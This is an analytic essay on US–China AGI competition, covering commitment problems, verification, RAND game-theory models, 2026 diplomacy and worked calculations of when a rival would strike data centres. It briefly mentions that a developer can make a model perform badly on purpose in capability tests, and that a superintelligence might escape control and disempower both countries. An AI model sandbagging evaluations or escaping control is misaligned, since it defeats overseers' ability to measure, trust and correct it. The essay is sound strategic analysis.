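In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons that physically cannot fire unless someone has attacked their owner. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use, but these restrain individual officers, not the government. An American shield would reassure China only if Chinese inspectors could confirm that its lock worked and that the United States could not remove the lock and was not building unlocked weapons elsewhere.

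The lock also has to detect whether an attack has happened, but the United States might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and China might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler rule is easier to enforce, such as a missile disabling itself when it enters Chinese airspace, which only requires it to detect its own location.

Missile defence shows a further problem with the idea. Even purely defensive interceptors, which fire only at incoming missiles, could support an American first strike by stopping China's retaliation. In Pimpale's account of how AI might make a disarming strike possible, interceptors stop the few missiles that survive it. To reassure China, a missile shield would therefore have to let through retaliation for an American first strike, and it is hard to imagine an American government building such a shield.

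#### Automatic punishment

The third measure would lock or destroy valuable American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. For example, a switch might cut the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this with the UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. European governments used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back.

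The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is a less helpful precedent than it looks, because its only penalty fell on Iran, by far the weaker side. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran had no remedy under the deal's procedure for handling violations.

Governments may also dislike automatic commitments on principle. In the *Introduction* to a book on tied hands, Reiter (2025) argues that states nearly always avoid such commitments. Alliance treaties contain loopholes, and states do not let machines decide for them when to go to war. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to choose later. If he is right, governments avoid the kind of signal that can demonstrate restraint and prefer one that cannot. But Reiter studied promises to fight, which can drag a state into a ruinous war. A promise not to attack carries no such risk, so governments might let it bind them more tightly. They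 would probably still want an exception for self-defence or for defending an ally. The United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as helping to defend Israel.

### Who would have to make the promise

In Patell and Guest's game, A is a single actor that builds the AI and decides how to use it. In the United States, private companies build the most capable systems and write their specifications, while the government commands the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The companies would therefore have to make any promise about how AI systems behave, and the government would have to make any promise about the use of force.

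A company can keep its technology out of a military project, but it can't stop the project. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after many employees protested. The Pentagon continued with other contractors. If one developer designed its systems to respect sovereignty, the government could buy from another, train its own model or put pressure on the developer. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first, though it is less clear that the act could force a company to remove a rule from its model.

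A government promise also has to cover every company. Suppose five developers have systems powerful enough to matter, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of dropping the rule. If an aggressive president needs only one unrestricted system, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one developer drops the rule, which is 14 per cent and above B's limit of 10 per cent. China would also want to know about any separate versions the companies made for the armed forces, which are the least likely to be public.

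The penalties can also fall on people other than the leader who breaks the promise. Companies own most of the chips that the United States might place in escrow, so their shareholders would bear much of the loss if a president broke the promise. A president who personally loses little has less reason to keep it, as in Jackson and Morelli's account of biased leaders.

Legislation could close some of these gaps. Congress could require any AI system that the government buys to include the rule, make the rule hard to remove, and compensate companies for the chips they put at risk. The state would then be making the promise, and the companies would carry it out. A later Congress could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public, which would give B some warning.

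### When the rival is unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise of restraint is hard to make if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, though it may be possible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They think it is much easier in the more realistic case, in which rivals are unsure both of American intentions and of whether AI will bring such an advantage.

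B will wait if the chance that A gains a decisive advantage, multiplied by the chance that A then uses it, is no higher than the 10 per cent limit. If the advantage is certain, B can tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance of aggression. If there is only one chance in three that A gains it, B can tolerate 30 per cent. Suppose diplomacy, published rules and stronger congressional oversight together cut the chance of aggression from 40 to 25 per cent. If A's advantage were certain, B would still not wait, because 25 per cent is far above the limit. With one chance in three of an advantage, the same cut would reduce B's overall risk from 13 to 8 per cent, and B would wait.

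Uncertainty also makes the penalties heavier, because a state that may never outgrow the need for allies and trade has more reason to protect its reputation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects AI to improve in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment brings the chance of total dominance. The United States could then show restraint in how it used each new capability. He also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he thinks they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

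Good behaviour with minor capabilities is limited evidence of future restraint, because an aggressive state would also behave well if it expected a larger gain later. The evidence is stronger if the state passes up real gains. If the United States could have used a new cyberweapon to settle a dispute in its favour and did not, China would learn more from that than from any statement.

Modest measures are most likely to work while a decisive advantage still seems doubtful. But at that stage American leaders have the least reason to think that China might attack, and so the least reason to accept limits on themselves. If they wait until the danger is obvious, China may already be confident that the United States will gain that advantage, and modest measures will no longer be enough.

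## Whether rivals could bargain over AGI development itself

A promise about how a state will use AGI has to hold after the state has grown stronger. States could instead agree on who builds AGI, and how quickly, while both sides still have the power to refuse. In Chadefaux's model, such a bargain removes the danger of war, provided that the states can trade whatever is shifting power and can see what the other has. The United States and China could slow down together, share AGI, or keep their capabilities roughly level.

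### Slowing down

An agreed pace would only need to slow the shift in power enough for A to compensate B along the way. But each side would need to know that the other had no secret project moving faster.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown itself. IFP, a Washington think tank, found "pacing" too vague to guide policy and proposed setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. Above a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff into safety research or serving customers.

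This version would keep many of AI's benefits, but it would be hard to enforce between rivals. The same chip can run research experiments or answer customers' questions, so an inspector who had counted every chip still could not tell whether a company had slowed down. A cap on the total number of chips would be much easier to check, but it would also restrict the ordinary uses of AI that IFP wants to protect.

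### Sharing AGI, or staying level

If the United States let China use an American AGI over the internet, China could easily check that the service worked. But the United States could cut off access, and doing so would be least risky for it once it was far ahead. Giving China a copy of the model would be a firmer concession, because the United States could not take it back. China would still need enough chips to run the copy and some assurance that the United States had not kept a better model.

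Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but also tends to increase its ability to attack. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. That suits the state giving the reward, but the recipient would depend on the giver's goodwill.

An agreement to keep the United States and China level in AI would require a measure of capability that both governments accept. The Washington Naval Treaty could rely on counting ships, but tests of AI would have to include unreleased systems, and a developer can make a model do badly on purpose. China is also behind, so the United States would have to give up part of its lead or help China catch up.

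American policy is moving the other way. On 16 November 2026 the US government tightened rules that aim to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. IFP wants the United States to develop verification technology and discuss AI risks with China, but seven of its 23 recommendations are meant to extend the American lead. A longer lead would give the United States more to bargain with, but the lead is also what China would most want the United States to give up.

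### Why AI is harder to inspect than uranium

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why nuclear inspections are a poor model for AI. Nuclear technology is specialized and has its own facilities. Governments could accept IAEA inspections because an inspector who visits a power station learns little about the country's conventional forces. AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, and its civilian and military versions can be almost identical. To check how a country uses its most general models, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how it applies them, all of which a rival could use against it.

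Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, and think better political relations would not remove it. They expect AI to cut the time needed to turn a civilian system into a weapon from months to hours.

Vaynman and Volpe's argument is strongest against a rule that allows civilian AI and forbids military AI. A limit on the pace of development would cover both, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. They could monitor chips and electricity, which are harder to hide than code. Vaynman and Volpe reply in effect that AI has no good choke points, since the Chinese company DeepSeek produced competitive models despite American restrictions on chips. DeepSeek's success suggests that developers can get more from each chip as their methods improve, in which case a fixed cap on chips would restrain them less every year. It doesn't show that a secret project could escape notice,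 because DeepSeek was not hiding.

IFP proposes a consortium to improve inspection technology by building prototypes, equipment for testing them, and one fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' computing power without their consent.

Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep military systems recognizable rather than control AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require AI-enabled weapons to carry verifiable digital marks or run on separate hardware. Long-range rockets offer a partial precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed military missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the launchers stayed above ground, which made them easy to tell apart.

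This might make ordinary military competition safer, but it would not limit who builds AGI or when. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. Under those assumptions, neither side has much reason to fear a sudden shift in power. If the assumptions are wrong, one member of the cartel could still end up with an AGI that the others lacked, even if the cartel marked every missile.

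### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first and receive $A$, while the other receives a smaller amount $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to $x$, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose $c$, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control of the AI, or conflict between great powers.

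Accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

The left side is what a country gains on average by being the only one to accelerate. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 40, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a 30 per cent chance of being first. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, so the left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

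| One country's choice | Cost 5, rival at baseline | Cost 5, rival accelerates | Cost 20, rival at baseline | Cost 20, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 53 | 70 | 38 |
| Accelerate | 77 | 65 | 62 | 50 |

When the cost is 5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and get 65 each, although each would get 70 if both held back. When the cost is 20, each country does best to hold back as long as its rival does, so neither would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back. But if either expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too.

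Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger in the same way. If one country thought the cost was 5 and the other thought it was 20, the first would accelerate whatever the second did. The second would then do better to accelerate too, for a payoff of 50 instead of 38, so the less worried country would decide the pace for both.

In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly, AGI may arrive in any round, and they benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and when steady development brings large interim benefits. The countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if either one cheats. If the interim benefits are the same at any pace and the cost is 5, this threat is enough to sustain cooperation as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is below about 42 per cent.

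That result assumes that a country notices cheating after one round. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of AGI, a country gains from cheating if it can hide it for six years. With a 20 per cent chance, three years are enough, so inspectors have to detect cheating faster when AGI seems closer.

Sharing would help in this model too. If the winner gave the loser 18 of its 100, the gap between first and second place would shrink from 60 to 24, and the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 12 to 4.8, just under the cost of 5. But the commitment problem arises again, because the winner would have to hand over the 18 after it had won.

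Neither country can attack in this model. If both keep to the baseline, one still finishes second and receives 40, and the model leaves out the possibility that this country would rather fight. The cost $c$ may include the danger of war between great powers, but only as a fixed penalty that comes with AGI. So Abraham and colleagues explain how rivals might avoid a reckless race, but not how the loser of a careful race would respond.

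### Root's model, with sabotage and strikes

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. In the terms used here, a strike to stop a rival's project before it succeeded would be preventive.

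Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support cooperation, while in Root's model it makes matters worse. The difference may arise because cooperation in a repeated game depends on the threat of later punishment, and a country that could win outright with a new weapon, or disable its rival's project, might have little to fear from that threat.

Both models allow cooperation when the countries fear AI itself enough. In the last version of Root's model, the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation can give both countries reason to support nonproliferation. Cooperation based on fear requires each government to believe that the other is also afraid, though neither model relies on trust between them.

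### What the governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. Evaluators in American companies could gain useful inspection experience, but China would have little reason to rely on them unless it had some say in choosing them.

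American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). On 25 September, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, the United States announced a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was due to meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

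Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

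Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes Xi urging both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement about military decisions.

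The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", a change from his position in September. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump described them as something for "the two of us", whereas China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called in October for global rules, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

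### Whether these are commitments

None of these steps is a commitment in the theory's sense, because neither country has given up any strength or accepted a limit on AGI development, and neither would face a set penalty for changing its mind. The incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, such as one side mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but that is an information problem rather than a commitment problem. A country could keep humans in charge of every military decision and still use AGI to find its rival's submarines.

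Exchanging testing methods would not bind anyone, but it might make a binding agreement attractive. In both RAND models, countries find it easier to cooperate when each thinks the danger is high, and officials who run the same tests on their AI models are more likely to reach similar estimates of it.

For now, the more likely failure is that the United States and China won't agree to a limit at all. Inspectors could check a rough limit on large data centres without reading anyone's code, but neither government has publicly offered the other even that. The United States wants to keep its lead, and China is unlikely to accept a limit that would preserve it. Doubts about verification may explain some of this reluctance, but even with perfect inspection, a government that wanted to stay ahead would have reason to impose the American chip restrictions.

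Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that does not require a bargain. The United States would make its AI systems harder to disrupt and prepare defences against a rival's new weapons, whatever the pace of progress. China would not have to consent or open its laboratories, though it would have no more reason than before to trust the United States.

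A serious AI accident could quickly persuade both governments to limit AGI development. Verification would then become the main obstacle, because they could agree to a limit within weeks but might need years to build and test the equipment to enforce it. In the example with a cost of 5 and a 20 per cent yearly chance of AGI, a country that expected to go undetected for three years would sign the agreement and cheat.

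## Whether a rival would expect an AGI breakthrough and gain by attacking

If China had no verifiable limit or credible promise to rely on, it would have to judge for itself whether an American breakthrough was coming and whether an attack would leave it better off. Both judgements would rest on forecasts, and either could be wrong.

### Belief and reality

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception. Even if Fearon is right that AGI could not disarm a nuclear power, a government that believed it could might still launch a preventive attack. Miles Brundage similarly argues in his chapter that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought its rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent.

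Mistaken beliefs can also help prevent war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, since nobody has yet seen one. They think this complacency makes governments underestimate the danger of losing control of AI, but also makes preventive war less likely.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. How seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous depended partly on how large and lasting they thought China's advantage would be. This is modest evidence, because participants did not face the consequences of their choices, and those who already distrusted China might both fear its AGI more and favour tougher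 measures.

Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, argues in the newsletter *Import AI 430* that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI may become help them prepare but also give them a reason to attack.

Chinese leaders can already see public American calls to win the race for advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and the 2024 proposal by a commission advising Congress for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for such a race are also reasons against it. The race makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, but then a rival would have strong reason to fight before it lost the race. They do not address whether the rival could foresee the breakthrough or whether an attack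 would stop it.

### What a rival could see

Satellites can show how many data centres a country has and roughly how much electricity they use, but not what the computers are working on. Companies also keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, so published test scores lag behind the best existing models.

A spy inside a leading company would fill many of the gaps in a rival's knowledge. Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely, partly because he doubts that American companies can keep it out. But he points out that influential figures in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore have accurate reports and still draw the wrong conclusion. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is also much harder than tracking its development.

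Suppose China thinks an American project has a 10 per cent chance of success within a year, and then learns that the project's research has doubled in pace. If such a speed-up is four times as likely when success is near as when it isn't, China should raise its estimate to about 31 per cent. That is above the 22 per cent at which B attacked in the example based on Bas and Coe's model, but it still leaves more than a two-thirds chance that the project is not about to succeed. New data centres would be much weaker evidence, because companies also build them to serve ordinary customers.

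Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that this period of ambiguity is more dangerous than AGI itself. She calls it the "pre-AGI zone" and compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She recommends moving through the zone quickly, with enough openness for governments to observe one another's progress. She thinks AGI, once it arrives, could reduce misunderstanding by simulating how each side would react in a crisis.

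Kreps's argument works best for wars that start by mistake. A rival that knew the United States would gain a decisive advantage next year would not be miscalculating, and it would have more reason to attack than one that was unsure. Faster development also leaves the leading state less time to compensate its rival. Kreps expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, but Brundage predicts AI that can match people at purely digital work by the end of 2027. Brundage also thinks haste causes accidents. The collection's editors add that competition may make the openness Kreps relies on less likely, and Kreps acknowledges that a country that opens up alone may lose out.

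#### Two kinds of doubt

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI could strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking great risks. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what leaders are unsure about.

Doubt about whether AGI would bring dominance makes an attack less attractive, because the attack might prevent something that would never have happened. Doubt about when AGI will arrive can have the opposite effect. If B knew that A's breakthrough was exactly five years away, it could have four years of peace before deciding whether to attack. If the breakthrough had a one in four chance of coming in any year, waiting would never be safe, and in Bas and Coe's model B would attack at once. A sceptical government that becomes convinced of AGI's importance, but still can't tell how close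 it is, would therefore be especially dangerous.

### Burdette and Demelash's framework

Burdette and Demelash set out four variables that affect whether a state would use force to stop a rival's AGI:

- how large, fast and lasting the state expects the shift in power to be
- how well an attack would work
- what an attack would cost, including any escalation
- whether the state thinks that conflict with its rival, or extreme demands from it, will come anyway

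Most of these are close to Fearon's conditions. The fourth also covers the belief in inevitable war that Renshon found in leaders who attacked.

They think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country to develop it. Leaders who believed they could keep a rival from gaining these advantages without starting a general war might gamble on an attack. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and little reason to attack.

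Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to preventive action. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

The May 2025 working paper and the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, both reach this conclusion, but the working paper compares the chances of "preventive war" in the two situations, while the revision compares the chances of "preventive attacks". The new term fits AGI better because a state could sabotage a data centre without starting a war. The change also means that the low probability applies only to war, so Burdette and Demelash may not consider sabotage equally unlikely.

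Three differences could explain why a state with an AGI monopoly would be more likely to attack than a rival trying to prevent one. The monopolist no longer has to guess whether AGI can be built or what it can do. It may also be able to use AGI to make its attack more effective. And its lead is temporary, as in Bas and Coe's model, whereas a rival trying to prevent the monopoly can still hope to catch up or that the leader will fail.

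Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks less effective, and so less likely, for example by spreading AI work across hardened data centres with spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience. But the transition could be risky. If China saw the United States start moving its most important computers underground, it might conclude that an attack would work for only another year or two.

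### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of attack to keep the peace. They think rivals will sabotage any state that tries to dominate through superintelligence, and that states will therefore give up the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, rivals "would not stand idly by" if an American monopoly on power were imminent, and MAIM will become the default as countries realize this.

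The argument resembles Debs and Monteiro's result that a believable threat of attack stops a state from arming if its rival can see what it is doing. It therefore depends on visibility, which AI projects lack. AI projects also give a rival no clear event to respond to, comparable to an enemy launch in nuclear deterrence. Even the shift to AI improving itself is gradual, and Delaney notes that the United States could add computing power in steps too small to provoke a response.

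Delaney replies that NATO countries have never specified exactly when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, and that the uncertainty itself probably makes Russia more careful. Delaney adds that China could show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage and increasing the pressure. That would work only if American officials recognized the sabotage as a warning, rather than taking it for a technical fault or the work of criminals.

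The LessWrong essay on AI competition and war draws a more pessimistic conclusion from Fearon's theory. It argues that if only one country developed superintelligence, that country would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, so its rivals could rationally attack first. The essay treats this incentive as a cause of war and does not suggest that the threat of attack will restrain the leader. Mazarr also rejects a strategy of threatening preventive war, and would rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

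### Delaney's three premises

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three premises. First, China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone. Second, if China expects this, it attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. Third, if China does so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

He puts the first premise at about 70 per cent and the other two at about 60 per cent each. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that China's threats or attacks would slow American AI in this way.

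Delaney's estimates imply a 42 per cent chance that the first two premises hold, and a 17 per cent chance that they hold but the United States does not back down. Many of those cases need not lead to war, because the United States might rebuild its data centres elsewhere without retaliating. If one in four did, the chance of war would be about 4 per cent. That would be alarming for two countries with nuclear weapons, although Burdette and Demelash could call it low in absolute terms.

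#### Would China expect to lose its power?

Delaney lowers his estimate because China's leaders may find predictions of American dominance too speculative to act on. He also thinks the pace of development matters, since a sudden breakthrough might catch China unawares and very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead.

Delaney gives one reason for China to fear an American superintelligence whatever the United States intends. The United States might lose control of it, and the AI might then disempower both countries. No American promise of restraint would reassure a government worried about this. Such a government might accept a joint slowdown, though, because a Chinese superintelligence could escape control too. Delaney thinks an offer by China to limit its own AI would make the United States more likely to back down.

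#### Would China attack?

The possible attacks range from cyberattacks and hired saboteurs to killing researchers, firing missiles at data centres, and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to disable electronics. Delaney considers each step much less likely than the one before.

Missile strikes carry a particular danger because American commanders could mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. The long-range missiles China could use to reach the United States, the DF-41 and DF-5B, normally carry nuclear warheads, and the United States apparently could not tell whether an incoming one was conventional.

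Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. But if it became obvious that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, they think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. That crisis ended peacefully, but one over AI could be harder to settle, because Kennedy could check from photographs that the Soviet Union had removed its missiles, and no photograph could confirm that a rival had deleted an algorithm.

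#### Would the United States back down?

Delaney thinks most Americans would care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance. But their leaders might see backing down as weakness, or doubt that China was serious, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. They might also expect to continue developing AGI in protected data centres.

Delaney notes that this premise affects the second. Chinese leaders are less likely to attack if they expect the United States to retaliate. An American threat to retaliate would therefore reduce the chance of an attack but make any attack that happened more dangerous.

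### Waiting, a limited strike and war

Burdette and Demelash's variables allow a rough calculation of a rival's expected loss from waiting. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose A leads in AGI and its rival, B, would lose 100 if A dominated it. B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A gains a decisive advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that A then uses it to dominate B. The overall risk of domination is 15 per cent, so B's expected loss from waiting is 15.

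B could instead make a limited strike on A's data centres. B would lose 2 from reduced trade and conventional retaliation, and the strike would have a 50 per cent chance of delaying A by two years. In each year of delay, B has a 20 per cent chance of removing the danger for good, for instance by catching up or protecting its missiles, so a two-year delay gives it a 36 per cent chance. The strike also has a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, in which B would lose 200.

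Write $W$ for the loss from waiting, $k$ for the direct cost of attacking, $e$ for the chance of nuclear war, $N$ for its cost, $s$ for the chance that the attack works, and $f$ for the chance that the delay removes the danger. The expected loss from attacking is

$$k + eN + (1-e)\,W\,(1-sf)$$

For the limited strike this is 2 + 4 + 0.98 × 15 × 0.82, or about 18, so B should wait.

The third option is a full conventional war to end A's project permanently. Suppose this costs B 20, has an 80 per cent chance of working, and carries a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war. The table shows how the three options compare as B becomes more afraid.

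| Risk that A will dominate B | Loss from waiting | Loss from a limited strike | Loss from war | Best for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 18 | 62 | Wait |
| 50% | 50 | 46 | 68 | Strike |
| 90% | 90 | 78 | 74 | War |

With these numbers, B waits if the risk is below about 31 per cent, strikes if it is between 31 and 84 per cent, and goes to war if it is higher. Even if A's AI stays the same, B can move from one row to another just by changing its mind about what the AI will do or what A will do with it.

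The other numbers matter too, but how much depends on B's fear. The next table shows when a limited strike becomes better than waiting if one number changes at a time.

| Number | Starting value | Needed if the risk of domination is 15% | Needed if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the strike works | 50% | Even 100% is not enough | More than 28% |
| Delay gained | 2 years | Nearly 7 years | Just over 1 year |
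| Chance of nuclear war | 2% | Below 0.4% | Below 4.4% |

If B thinks domination is fairly unlikely, making strikes more accurate hardly matters. An attack with almost no risk of escalation could tempt B, most obviously a cyberattack. An attack that caused a six-month delay, Delaney's threshold, would give B about an 11 per cent chance of removing the danger. If the attack has an even chance of succeeding, it is worth about 0.8 to B, the same as avoiding a 0.4 per cent chance of nuclear war. Governments already hack one another routinely, so they might think a cyberattack's risk of causing nuclear war is lower than that.

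Delay may be worth much more in AI than it is in this calculation. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, so if China kept working while American data centres lay idle, it might catch up within a year. If a one-year delay gave B a four in five chance of safety, the strike would barely be worth making even at a 15 per cent risk. But the United States would probably attack Chinese data centres in return, and each further round of attacks would add to the risk of nuclear war.

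Full war makes sense for B only if it is fairly unlikely to turn nuclear. If B puts the risk of domination at 90 per cent but thinks war has more than a 22 per cent chance of turning nuclear, it should prefer a limited strike. Above 29 per cent, war is also worse than waiting. A war meant to destroy the other side's most valued industry would probably carry a risk at least that high, so this calculation is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely. It gives less reason to think that cyberattacks and sabotage are unlikely.

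#### Attacking to keep a monopoly

The same calculation applies to A after it has built AGI. Suppose A is 95 per cent sure that B will soon build its own, and that A would then lose 30 because it could no longer dictate terms. A's expected loss from waiting is 28.5. If A has the same limited strike available, and each year of delay gives it a 20 per cent chance of securing its lead for good, it gains by striking as long as the chance of nuclear war is below 1.8 per cent. If AGI raises the strike's chance of success to 80 per cent, that limit rises to 3.5 per cent.

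B, trying to prevent a monopoly by A that carries a 15 per cent risk of domination, could accept less than 0.4 per cent. A has far less to lose than B but is much more likely to lose it. This supports Burdette and Demelash's ranking of the two situations, though different numbers could reverse it. If B became convinced that A would dominate it, B would have the stronger reason to attack.

The United States did not start a preventive war during its nuclear monopoly, which is a reason not to read too much into the ranking. But it was short of the means to attack in the late 1940s, and a state with AGI might have more of them.

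#### When a war has already begun

A conflict over something else would change B's calculation even if its view of AGI stayed the same. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

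If a war were under way, B in the example would already have suffered the direct losses from a strike, and much of the risk of nuclear war would exist whether or not B hit data centres. At a 15 per cent risk of domination, B would then strike if doing so added less than about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, compared with 0.4 in peacetime. Most attacks on reactors and enrichment plants fit this pattern, as they took place in wars that had begun for other reasons. Similarly, in March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.
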